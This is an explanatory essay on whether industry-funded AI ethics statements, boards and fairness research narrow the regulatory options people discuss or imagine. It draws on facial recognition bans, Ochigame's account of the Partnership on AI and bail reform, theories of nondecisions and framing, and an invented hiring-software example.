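# Does Industry-Funded Ethics Talk Narrow the Rules People Can Imagine for Technology?

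## What the claim says

In 2019 American cities and technology companies responded differently to the same complaints about facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. On May 14 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city personnel from buying or using it (World Economic Forum, 2019). The ban covered the police, and Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, described it as the first of its kind in a US city. The reason given in the ordinance is that the technology's danger to civil rights and liberties "substantially outweighs" its supposed benefits, according to American City & County's *San Francisco becomes first city to ban municipal use of facial recognition*.

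Meanwhile, the companies that developed the software were trying to make it fair. Microsoft (2018) had announced six principles for its facial recognition work, with fairness listed first. IBM released a million annotated images of faces, hoping to make such systems fairer and more accurate, according to VentureBeat's *IBM releases Diversity in Faces, a dataset of over 1 million annotations*. A city that bans the software has decided whether it should have the software at all, a question that a company leaves aside when it evens out the error rates on the assumption that somebody will use it.

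Critics argue that the ethics language technology companies pay for (published principles, advisory boards, fairness software, university research) improves the companies' image and also confines public debate to voluntary principles and technical adjustments, leaving out bans, public control and wider social change. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student researcher in an AI ethics group at MIT, made this case in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept in 2019. Scholars have argued over the article since, and *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprinted it.

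### Three levels of regulation

Ochigame sorts the possible rules for a technology into three levels. The lowest is self-regulation, in which companies set their own ethical principles and can break or withdraw them without legal penalty. The middle level is moderate regulation, laws that encourage or require technical adjustments without cutting much into profits. The highest is restrictive regulation, laws that ban a technology or sharply limit where anyone may use it. Ochigame charges that the industry supports the first two levels but not the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" makes this position respectable. Big firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, since they can pay for compliance staff more easily than their smaller rivals can.

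Microsoft's own proposals illustrate the middle level. In *Facial recognition*, a post of December 2018, Microsoft asked governments to start passing laws in 2019. Vendors would have to explain in plain terms what their systems can and cannot do, and let independent testers check them for errors and bias. Qualified people would have to review results before anyone used them for decisions that might injure consumers or limit their freedom or privacy. Shops would have to post notices, and customers who came in anyway would count as having consented. Microsoft said the law should not "deprive commercial establishments of this new technology".

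One of Microsoft's proposals in the post does not fit neatly into the scheme. It would require police to have a court order before using facial recognition to follow a particular person through public places, except in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. Like a restrictive rule, it limits where police may use the software, but it lets them buy the software and leaves many other uses unrestricted.

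A second difficulty is that profit is part of Ochigame's definition of the middle level. If "moderate" means whatever costs companies little, then the finding that companies support moderate rules is close to true by definition. Sorting laws by their legal effect avoids this circularity. A law can leave a given use to the company's discretion, permit it on conditions, or forbid it. The court-order proposal stays in the middle under this test because it sets a strict condition. San Francisco's ordinance restricts city departments but doesn't change what private shops may do.

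Even so, the scale measures only law. It doesn't cover public ownership of AI systems or ways of addressing the underlying problem without the technology. Powles, a critic of the large technology companies, has called for "a whole range of alternatives" between private and public control, and the scale omits most of them.

### How company AI ethics arose, 2016 to 2019

Statements of AI principles multiplied quickly. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites a review of 36 prominent ones, of which 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018.

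Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* traces the company's first principles to 2016. On September 28 that year, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) presented it as a forum for open discussion that would also work out best practices. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, the founders said it would not lobby governments, at least for the moment, but Ochigame later accused it of trying to influence legislation.

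A $27 million fund for work on AI ethics and governance followed on January 10, 2017, with the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center as its anchor institutions. The fund was only loosely "industry-funded". Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists foundations and wealthy individuals as donors but no technology company, though most of the money came from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as Ochigame's article disclosed.) The fund proposed to study questions including what controls would minimize harm from AI, and how engineers and entrepreneurs could keep the ability to "innovate, create and profit".

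Most of the familiar principles and tools date from 2018. Microsoft's principles appeared on January 17 in *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018), which listed fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. A series of scandals followed. In March the press revealed that a political marketing firm had obtained the private data of more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google was building software for the Pentagon. In May it revealed that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police departments.

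Facebook's *AI at F8 2018* (2018) declared a "commitment to the ethical development and deployment of AI" that same May. The company was also testing Fairness Flow, a tool to check whether an algorithm gives worse results to people of a particular race, gender or age. Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias* reported that Facebook first tried the tool on the algorithm that matches job seekers with employers. In September IBM released a free toolkit for programmers. According to IBM's *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, it contains measures of unwanted bias in data and models, and nine algorithms for reducing it.

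Google's principles had a more contentious origin. Thousands of its employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, the Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and dozens had resigned. The principles appeared on June 7, 2018, and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, linked them to that revolt. Google set seven objectives and named four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. So at least one company ethics text did contain prohibitions. They resembled restrictive rules, but they were self-regulation, and Google remained free to drop them.

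Google announced an outside advisory council on March 26, 2019, and dissolved it nine days later, after critics inside and outside the company attacked its choice of members. On April 18, Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reported the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's charge that companies had created an "industry" of "ethics washing". San Francisco's supervisors voted less than a month later.

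### Three versions of the claim

Critics often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The most familiar claim is that ethics talk lowers demand for regulation, because people who see a company policing itself feel less need for the law to do so. Metzinger made this kind of complaint when he said that firms fund ethics research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation.

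People could also keep demanding laws but demand milder ones. The harm would then be to the range of options, meaning the possible rules that participants in a debate take seriously. Framing and agenda-setting might both narrow that range. A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. For example, better training data looks like the remedy if the trouble with facial recognition is that it misidentifies women of color, but it makes things worse if the trouble is surveillance. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems and remedies people discuss at all, before anyone votes on them. Green addresses both in arguing that tech ethics centers debate on how to build better technology and neglects whether to build it. Daily Nous' *When There's no Fun in Funding* makes a similar complaint about externally funded university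 research, where questions about whether a technology is desirable, or what else might solve the problem, tend to get dropped.

Powles and Nissenbaum go further in *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the search for a science of fairness "has limited the entire imagination of ethics, law, and the media". Imagination here means the rules and social arrangements that people can describe without prompting and would take seriously. A debate can narrow without limiting imagination in this sense. For example, a campaigner who privately wants a ban may testify only about bias tests because the committee will listen to nothing else. She can still imagine a ban, unlike someone to whom the idea never occurs.

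| Version | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower demand for regulation | People who have just read about a company's ethics measures want less binding law than similar people who have not; legislators drop bills and cite company pledges as the reason | Support for binding law holds steady or rises after people learn of such measures |
| Fewer options under discussion | Bans become rarer in hearings, news coverage and research as company ethics language or money arrives, and other causes do not explain the change | Bans stay on the agenda in the same places, or arrive there because ethics research exposed a harm |
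| Weaker imagination | In answer to open questions, people who have absorbed the ethics frame name fewer or milder alternatives, and wave away a ban when someone suggests it | They name bans, public control or social reforms as readily as anyone else |

The events of 2018 and 2019 already help distinguish these versions. A company that lobbies for legislation, as Microsoft did, is hardly lowering demand for legislation in general, but it may still crowd out a ban by drawing attention and support to a different remedy. The city bans are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the imagination claim, because supervisors in the industry's home region thought of a ban and passed it, with one vote against, at the height of the industry's ethics campaign.

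Critics can reply that more places would have done the same without the campaign. That may be true, but examples alone cannot establish it. Showing it would require comparing people who met the ethics language with similar people who did not, or places or periods with more and less of it. Ordinary lobbying can also keep a ban off the agenda, as can police departments finding the software useful. And a shorter list of options is no loss if the missing one was bad. Whether facial recognition should be banned is a separate question from whether ethics talk hid the possibility.

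### Effects and motives

Ethics washing means using ethics statements, boards or research funding to appear responsible while avoiding binding limits. Academic writers disagree about whether it requires bad intent. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found definitions based on intentions, behavior, or both. They chose behavior because outsiders can observe it. Their leading example is Google's short-lived council, whose unpaid members would have met four times a year. The company's research teams were free to ignore the council's advice, so it would have had no power to change anything, however serious its members were.

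The claim that ethics talk narrows debate is about effects, so it can be true even if every funder and researcher is sincere. Ochigame alleges a deliberate lobbying strategy, but also writes that the effort to shape research succeeded "regardless of individual actors' intentions". Ochigame credits Cynthia Dwork, a founder of research on algorithmic fairness who worked at Microsoft, with honest intentions. Internal emails that revealed a plan would therefore be relevant to blame, but wouldn't show whether the plan worked.

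Narrowing could happen without ethics washing. Suppose a company promises facial recognition that is equally accurate for every group, accepts a law that requires it, and delivers. The company has kept its promise and has not avoided a binding limit. This case still worries Powles and Nissenbaum, who argue that such repairs perfect "vast instruments of surveillance" and let the builders claim a victory for fairness. Clumsy ethics washing may also widen the debate, as Google's council arguably did by giving critics their best-known example.

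The last ambiguity is in the term "ethics talk". Green recounts that when Ochigame's article appeared, some readers objected that tech ethics is a broad movement that includes scholars and activists who expose harms. Others, including prominent critics of the industry, answered that they had never called their own work "ethical AI" and that the label belonged to the companies. If only tame work counts as ethics talk, then ethics talk is tame by definition and there is nothing to investigate. Classifying work by who funded it avoids this problem, but some of the industry-funded work doesn't fit the claim easily. According to Ochigame, the AI Now Institute at New York University received some of its funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. Yet its *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) has sections on the limits of technological "fixes" and on why ethics is not enough.

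## How ethics language could narrow the options, and the case that it widens them

A company's ethics principles cannot stop a legislator from proposing a ban, so if they narrow public debate, they must do it indirectly. Political scientists and sociologists described several ways this can happen long before anyone wrote principles for AI. Some of their theories assume only that people keep quiet about what they want, while others assume that people's wants or ideas of what is possible have changed.

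### Issues that never come to a vote

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a conflict depends largely on who joins in. The losing side therefore wants to draw in bystanders who may help it, while the winning side wants to keep the quarrel private. Institutions also favor some conflicts over others, which Schattschneider called the mobilization of bias. A court, for example, will hear a complaint about a broken contract but not one about low wages in general.

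A company ethics board fits the pattern because it gives employees who object to a project somewhere to take the objection inside the company, which keeps the public out of it. Schattschneider also observed that one dispute can displace another. If the dispute about facial recognition is over how accurate it should be, people who want it banned have no side to join. On this argument, ethics talk leaves fewer options under discussion even if nobody has changed their mind about a ban.

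Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed the idea in two articles, published in 1962 and 1963. Many of their colleagues studied power by looking at who won when a city made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a group can also use its power to confine decisions to safe questions, so the dangerous ones never come up. They called the result a nondecision. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear seeming disloyal or expect no support. The policy stays in place without a vote that a researcher could study.

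The professor knows exactly what he would change, and the campaigner who testifies only about bias tests wants a ban. Both examples illustrate how the options people discuss can narrow even when they can still imagine others.

Nondecisions are hard to study because they can have many causes. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) raises the objection that the term fails to separate covert control from a general mobilization of bias. If a legislature never discusses a ban on facial recognition, companies may have quietly lobbied against one, or the legislature may have a habit of choosing mild remedies. Company ethics talk could contribute to either cause, or to neither. The encyclopedia entry *Nondecision Making* says that people can challenge the mobilization of bias by bringing more participants into a decision and giving them more knowledge. If so, an ethics program that did this would widen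 the debate.

### Power over what people want

Steven Lukes, a political theorist, argued in 1974 that Bachrach and Baratz should have looked beyond grievances that people held but could not get heard. He thought power was most effective when it kept grievances from forming, by shaping what people perceive and want until the existing order seems natural or they can see no alternative to it. Of the theories about power, this one is closest to the claim about weaker imagination. It could also explain lower demand for regulation, if people come to think of self-regulation as the normal way to run a technology company.

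Manufactured agreement is hard to tell from ordinary agreement. Someone who does not want a ban may never have thought of one, or may have considered it and decided against it. Lukes appealed to what people would want if they could choose free of other people's power, but nobody can observe that directly, and researchers may be tempted to substitute their own preferences.

Lukes drew heavily on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, with little open lobbying on its part. Critics of industry-funded ethics need a similar comparison, though it might show only that an issue stayed off the agenda, as in Gary, where people could presumably still imagine clean air.

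### Frames and pictures of the future

Framing theory holds that people who accept a description of a problem are more likely to accept the remedy that goes with it. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in an influential 1993 account that frames define a problem, identify its cause, judge it morally and suggest a remedy. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the Journal of Social Computing, McNealy applies this idea to ethics, describes several ethics frames as vague and misleading promises, and calls for counternarratives.

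A frame can reduce the options people consider, and hearing no other frame for long enough might also weaken their ability to imagine others. Competing frames limit both effects. In experiments that the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other. It therefore matters how often people who hear about "fair" facial recognition also hear it described as surveillance.

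Some assumptions affect more than how people describe a single problem. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim proposed the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a shared, institutionally supported picture of a desirable future and the technology that will bring it about. In their comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, American institutions saw a dangerous force that a responsible state had to contain, while Korean institutions saw a means of national development. The same technology therefore raised different questions in the two countries.

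This theory supports the claim about weaker imagination. If everyone assumes that hiring will involve AI, people will argue about which AI to use rather than whether to use it. But imaginaries come from national history, government programs and schooling as well as company statements. A set of AI principles may repeat the assumption that AI is coming without having caused anyone to believe it.

In 2008, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, argued that an organization's appraisal of a technology can "close down" or "open up" choice. It closes down choice if it ends in a single recommendation, and opens it up if it compares several courses of action and shows how their ranking changes with different assumptions and values. He argued that any method can do either, whether it is risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis or a panel of citizens. For example, a citizens' panel closes down choice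 if its organizers ask only how to label a product.

An ethics review that considers only whether one product is fair enough to release excludes most of the available choices. A review could include them by considering how else the company, or the town, might solve the same problem. Stirling's distinction between "closing down" and "opening up" choices therefore supports the claim that ethics language narrows the options for some ethics work, and contradicts it for the rest.

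### An invented example: software that scores job interviews

Suppose a supermarket chain records video interviews with job applicants, and software scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Managers meet only those who score above 70. A newspaper then discovers that applicants with strong foreign accents score 12 points lower, on average, than others with similar work records.

People could respond in at least ten ways, and how they describe the problem determines which responses seem to address it. They could describe it as bias, meaning the software treats some groups worse than others, or as employer power, meaning the chain alone decides how to judge people who need work.

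| Response | Does it answer "bias"? | Does it answer "employer power"? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the scores for gaps between groups and publish the results | Yes | Hardly; the chain still sets the terms |
| Retrain the software on more varied interviews | Yes | No |
| Explain each score and let applicants appeal to a person | Yes | Partly; applicants gain some say |
| Require an independent license before anyone can sell the software | Yes, if the license depends on a bias test | Partly, if the licensing body weighs workers' interests |
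| Make the chain pay damages for discriminatory rejections | Yes | Partly; rejection now carries a risk |
| Return to human interviewers | Only if they are less biased than the software | Hardly; managers still choose |
| Ban the scoring of interviews by software | Only if nobody can fix the bias | Yes, though the chain keeps its other tools |
| Give the chain's workforce a veto over hiring software | Only if workers happen to object to the bias | Yes |
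| Put the software under public ownership, with publicly chosen criteria | Not in itself | Yes |
| Guarantee a public job to anyone who wants one | No | Yes; applicants can afford to walk away |

Calling the problem bias directly supports five responses, all of which let the chain keep using the software. Calling it employer power favors four others, including a ban. If the problem is bias, the case for a ban depends on whether engineers can close the 12-point gap. Closing the gap would not resolve the problem of employer power, and better software could make it worse, for example by picking out applicants who will accept low pay or are unlikely to join a union.

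The table shows what follows from each description, but it would take experiments to find out whether people who hear the word "bias" really forget about vetoes and public jobs. Technology companies also didn't invent the bias frame. Laws against discrimination in hiring are much older than the software, and the campaigners who won them were not trying to protect employers. A worker veto may also do little for the rejected applicants, who aren't part of the workforce.

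### The argument against company ethics

Critics of technology companies have applied these theories, but they differ on what ethics language displaces. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that it displaces law. Policymakers who feel that something must be done, but cannot or will not regulate, can choose ethics as the "easy" or "soft" option.

Wagner's main example is the European Commission's announcement that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why the Commission doesn't simply call for technology to respect the rights the Charter already protects, since people can go to court over a right but not over an ethical guideline. Wagner calls the result "potential fundamental rights", which the Commission would make binding only after companies had violated them often and publicly enough.

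In another example, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for DeepMind receiving the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

Wagner's argument bears mainly on the claim about lower demand for regulation, but it concerns demand among officials and doesn't show that voters wanted less law. Two examples also can't show that the Commission would have legislated sooner without the guidelines, and the Commission was threatening stricter rules at the time. Wagner notes that the EU had taken a much firmer approach to personal data with the General Data Protection Regulation. Voluntary steps might also raise demand for law, because taking them amounts to admitting that a technology needs limits. Researchers have tested whether such steps lower or raise that demand.

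Wagner accepts a role for ethics under six conditions. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and someone independent should oversee the work. The organization should explain its decisions and justify a stable list of standards. It should not let ethics replace human rights, and it should say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. These conditions would make an ethics program harder to fake. But a company could probably meet all six while discussing only how to improve a product, unless the outsiders insisted on asking whether the company should sell it at all.

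Green focuses more on how companies select among their critics' ideas. He cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which people responsible for ethics looked for practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". People who search this way find bias tests and pass over anything that would end a line of business. Sociologists would call the resulting debate thin, because participants treat the goal as settled and argue about means.

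Green also borrows the idea of corporatization, in which companies adopt a diluted version of a social movement's demands and gradually come to shape the movement itself. A movement is vulnerable when a demand can be turned into a product and when some members are willing to work with companies, because those members gain money and influence. Algorithmic fairness meets both conditions. Scholars who dislike the label "tech ethics" still find that grants, publications and policy influence are increasingly tied to it.

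This would shorten the list of options without hiding any of them. But Green describes tech ethics as a "terrain of contestation", meaning that people still disagree about whether the term covers moral justice, corporate values, legal risk or compliance with rules. Green thinks companies have enough influence to make their narrow version the dominant one. He also lists rival approaches that had emerged by 2021, including refusal and abolition, which is evidence that scholars and activists, at least, could still imagine them.

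In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) argues that AI principles are too vague to apply, that they sit in an industry and an education system that mostly ignore ethics, and that nobody enforces them. He concludes that the principles are dangerous as well as useless, because in a "zero-sum world" they can crowd out better work by using up money and expertise.

The argument depends mostly on the zero-sum premise, and Munn gives no figures for it. A company that had not spent money on principles might have spent it on advertising. Principles can also contribute to other remedies. Defenders of guidelines point to the engineering association IEEE, whose discussion document on AI ethics became the starting point for several technical standards, and standards can in turn support regulation.

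Munn's alternatives range from broad ones, such as confronting systems of oppression and consulting the communities that AI harms, to narrow ones, such as better-balanced datasets, audits, and documents that explain what a model can and cannot do. The narrow ones resemble the technical adjustments that other critics regard as the problem. Munn also calls Timnit Gebru's work exemplary and recommends work by Margaret Mitchell. According to Green, both had led Google's Ethical AI team before Google fired them. Industry-funded ethics therefore produced some of the research that Munn would replace it with.

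Critics who start from political economy doubt that companies could do better if they tried. They argue that a company that gives up profit for ethics will lose out to competitors that do not, so it keeps ethical proposals only if they are cheap or good for business. On this view, the academics and non-profits who work on AI ethics form a research network that the largest companies steer without employing its members. The companies keep whatever they can use, such as ways to adjust a product after a scandal.

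This version has the advantage of not depending on people being fooled, since research on "green washing", the environmental counterpart of ethics washing, suggests that audiences often see through it. It predicts fewer options in research and product design, but explains less about what the public can imagine. Its main weakness is that competition limits only what a company will do alone. A law that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of behaving well, which is one reason a company might ask for such a law. The steering also remains a theory until researchers show that company priorities change which questions people outside the companies study.

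More recent versions of the critique still contrast technical remedies with social ones. Parviainen's *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, a November 2024 conference paper, considers software that distributes social benefits. When someone finds bias in it, the industry tends to propose more accurate and complex software, and rarely a fairer tax system, a more equal distribution of income or more low-cost housing. Mühlhoff's *The Ethics of AI* (2025) argues that AI ethics will be "politically toothless" unless it treats AI as an extension of colonialism and of extractive industry. Both writers want ethics to ask larger questions, so they must think it can.

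### The case that ethics widens debate

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gave the best-known warning against taking the critique too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she defended moral philosophy against companies that misuse it and against critics who dismiss it because of that misuse. She calls this dismissal "ethics bashing" and, in a longer version of the paper in *Technology Ethics in Action*, identifies three mistakes in it.

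One mistake is to treat ethics and law as alternatives. Lawyers commit themselves to some moral view when they write or interpret a law, so it makes little sense to say that society needs law instead of ethics. Another mistake is to confuse moral inquiry with the self-interested politics of a company ethics board. Critics who call such a board a sham are making a moral judgment. The last mistake is to contrast ethics with social justice, because a serious account of right and wrong cannot ignore inequality.

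Bietti's discussion of surveillance shows how moral argument can add options. Surveillance may be wrong because people who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely, because it causes harm, such as discrimination, or because spying on people fails to respect them. Someone worried about harm might settle for reducing it, whereas someone who objects to the disrespect may want to ban surveillance completely.

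The same reasoning applies to the supermarket chain. If job applicants deserve a hearing from a person who can be asked questions and feel embarrassed about a bad decision, the chain should return to human interviewers. Describing the problem as "bias" or "employer power" did not directly support that response. The argument also supports banning the scoring software, however accurate it becomes. Both conclusions came from asking what the chain owes the people it interviews, without any new facts about the software.

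Bans need reasons, and San Francisco's appeal to civil rights and liberties was partly moral. Critics can fairly reply that the language of civil rights did not come from company principles. Even if moral reasoning can lead to a ban, it doesn't follow that industry-funded moral reasoning ever would.

Bietti largely agrees with them about that kind. An in-house philosopher or ethics board can advise on a product, she argues, but can hardly start a push for strict limits on AI in policing or credit scoring. She cites *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (Taylor and Dencik, 2020), which reports that corporate members of the expert group advising the European Commission insisted that the term "red lines" not appear in the document. This fits the pattern Bachrach and Baratz described, since somebody had thought of the prohibitions but the group's text did not put them forward for decision.

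Bietti's other example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts. She argues that it draws attention to individual posts and leaves the company free to design the algorithm that decides what users see.

Bietti states the strongest version of the claim, though cautiously, writing that ethics rhetoric "may have the effect of freezing popular imagination". She cites Ochigame's article as her source, so writers who cite Bietti for this effect have no evidence beyond what Ochigame supplied.

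Taylor and Dencik interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found that companies vary considerably in how they use ethics. Bietti mentions that the ethics board of Axon, a company that supplies the police, recognized the need for public oversight of facial recognition. But she attributes IBM's decision in June 2020 to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to political pressure after the police killing of George Floyd, not to the company's ethics procedures.

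Other defenders think ethics has become easy to misuse because it usually takes the form of a list of principles. Such a list sets out what individuals ought to do, and it can be written far from where anyone uses the technology. These defenders would begin with questions about power, drawing on the philosopher Raymond Geuss, who proposed that political thinking should start by asking who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. Phan and colleagues similarly ask what AI ethics itself does and whom it serves.

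In the supermarket case, Geuss's question draws attention to the employer's power. The chain scores applicants for its own benefit, using criteria they had no part in choosing. The question doesn't prescribe a remedy, but it makes the veto and the public job guarantee relevant in a way that asking whether the score is fair does not. Parviainen also wants ethicists to give reasons for solutions that involve no new technology. Some who take this approach conclude that the result is politics and should no longer be called ethics.

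Asking questions such as "who benefits?" would widen debate if the people asking them were free to publish the answers and act on them. But a company could easily add that question to its checklist and have a manager fill in "our customers".

The special issue that included Bietti's article is slight evidence for her view. It came out of a working group on ethical technology at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the two anchor institutions of the $27 million ethics fund. All the contributors had attended the group's weekly meetings between 2017 and 2020. Their articles include Penn's call to "decomputerize" and Cheung's proposals for running social networks in the public interest. At least in this setting, several years of talking about ethics did not prevent people from thinking of radical alternatives. However, they were scholars and activists with a professional interest in alternatives,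 so the public may be different.

### Does every frame narrow?

Every description of a problem leaves something out. Describing the problem as "employer power" makes bias tests look like a distraction, although an applicant with a foreign accent may care more about the missing 12 points than about who owns the software. If narrowing means only that a description favors some remedies over others, the critics narrow debate as much as the companies do.

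Viljoen, another contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues that industry can capture law as well as ethics, and that existing law helped create the conditions people now complain about. Limiting the debate to what courts will enforce would also leave out many of the options in the table, such as the public job guarantee, which is a matter for budgets.

Adding a second frame usually lengthens the list of possible responses. Describing the problem as "bias" directly supports five of the ten responses, describing it as "employer power" supports four more, and the argument from respect supports the last. So the charge against industry-funded ethics has to be that it makes one description so common, or so convenient to officials and researchers, that the others get little attention.

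The claim that ethics language narrows the options is most plausible where a company runs the discussion and sets the question. An ethics team asked to review the scoring software before its release will probably discuss accents and error rates, and nobody on it has the authority to propose a worker veto. The claim is weaker for a public hearing, where a union official or a rejected applicant can describe the problem differently. It might still hold if the council has read only company-funded research and has come to see bias tests as the reasonable position.

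## What insiders reported

When someone proposes a ban in a meeting and someone else strikes it out, the published text shows no trace of it. People who attended the meeting are therefore the best witnesses to the kind of narrowing that Bachrach and Baratz described. But people who lost an argument are more likely to write about it than people who won or never disagreed, so a few accounts can't establish how often companies remove options. Witnesses also can't know what the public would have thought if the option had stayed in.

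### The Media Lab and the bail bill

Ochigame worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab and helped distribute the $27 million ethics fund. Ochigame left on August 15, 2019, immediately after Ito published an apology for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. The Intercept published Ochigame's account that December.

Its most detailed episode concerns S.B. 10, a 2018 California law to abolish cash bail, the system in which people awaiting trial must put up money to stay out of jail. The law relied instead on risk assessment tools, which are statistical models that use facts such as criminal history to estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. It also required the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, to address "implicit bias" in the tools.

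In November 2018 the staff of the Partnership on AI, the technology companies' non-profit, asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council, writing that they saw "room to impact this legislation". In April of that year, the Partnership's director had told a congressional committee that the organization was merely a resource for policymakers.

Ochigame and three colleagues had studied risk assessment and opposed using it at all in decisions about whom to jail before trial. Ochigame argues that arrest and conviction records are a poor guide to what people have done, because they also reflect whom the police choose to stop, and that technical adjustments would not make the model fair. One colleague warned Ito by email that the draft statement would "validate" the tools by treating their faults as technical problems that better datasets could solve. Another wrote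 that universities and non-profits had no power in the Partnership and that their membership served to make it look legitimate. A coalition of Californian campaign groups also rejected the tools. The Partnership's statement instead set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", on subjects such as biased data, user training and evaluation after the tools were in use.

In December the four researchers urged Ito to quit the Partnership, and one suggested giving the money to groups that did more substantial work on criminal justice. The Media Lab remained a member, though Ito privately shared some of their objections. When David Siegel, co-chair of a hedge fund, proposed to him that social media companies regulate themselves through a body like the one that oversees Wall Street brokers, Ito expressed doubts about self-regulation and complained of the Partnership that "they water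 down stuff we try to say". In January 2019, according to Ochigame, Ito and the Partnership's founding co-chair, Mustafa Suleyman, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", although both said they had started with nobler intentions. Neither responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

The emails make this better evidence than memory alone, because people wrote them during the argument. They show that researchers raised outright rejection as an option and thought the draft left it out. However, Ochigame chose which emails to quote and was not neutral, having volunteered for Critical Resistance, a prison abolitionist group in the coalition. Ito's complaint was also milder than the researchers', since he objected to algorithms that "don't seem to work well", which leaves room for algorithms that do.

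The episode fits the claim that ethics talk shortens the list of options, but it fits poorly with the claim that such talk narrows what people can imagine. Four staff members at one of the best-funded AI ethics programs in the world concluded that courts shouldn't use a technology, and told their director so.

Ochigame also describes how companies and their executives influenced the field's research. Cynthia Dwork recalled in an interview that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising. She said Microsoft managers encouraged her to study it because the company was building a new advertising system and would profit from a service "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft declined to comment. Ito told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, on which AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should support. Encouraging one line of research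 or asking a friend whom to fund can influence what scholars study even when, as in both these stories, nobody forbids a question.

### What the Partnership published

The Partnership on AI released its work on risk assessment on April 26, 2019, eight months before Ochigame's article. The press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019), contains the list of topics that Ochigame quotes. It also contains, almost word for word, a sentence that Ochigame calls a "meek concession": many experts suggest that nobody can justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing.

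Ochigame doesn't mention that, in the same document, the Partnership advised policymakers either to avoid risk assessments "altogether for decisions to incarcerate" or to find ways to meet its ten requirements through future standards. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, said in the release that, as far as the contributors knew, no jurisdiction in the country was close to meeting all ten.

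The full document, the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, describes four standards by which a legislature could judge a tool: whether it is absolutely fair, as fair as the available data allow, better than current practice, or better than other possible reforms. Across the Partnership's discussions, participants widely considered the last standard the most appropriate, and the Partnership told legislatures to use it whenever they could. A group that wanted to confine debate to repairing the software would be unlikely to recommend comparing it with reforms that don't use it.

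In its conclusion, the Partnership wrote that one approach for jurisdictions was to stop using the tools in decisions to detain people until someone showed that the tools' problems had been overcome. It added that this need not slow reform, because advocacy groups had proposed alternatives to both cash bail and algorithms. The Partnership also anticipated the criticism that its requirements would legitimize the tools. It reported that many members feared officials would write easy-to-meet standards and then keep using the tools "without considering alternative reforms".

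The report's arrangement still gives Ochigame's complaint some support. The ten requirements fill most of its pages, and a hurried legislator might read them and miss two footnotes. One records that some of the Partnership's experts opposed the tools because they doubted that anyone could collect adequate data. The other describes Human Rights Watch's alternative, in which police would issue court summonses for minor offenses instead of making arrests, and people accused of serious crimes would get a full hearing with a lawyer.

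Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at the Partnership, recalled in *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* that the group could not agree on whether it would ever be appropriate to use such systems, but did agree on conditions a system would have to meet. A body that publishes what its members agree on will tend to publish conditions, because people who want a ban and people who want better software can both accept them. Rejection then becomes a minority view in a footnote without anyone suppressing it. This can happen without industry money, although that money may help determine who the members are.

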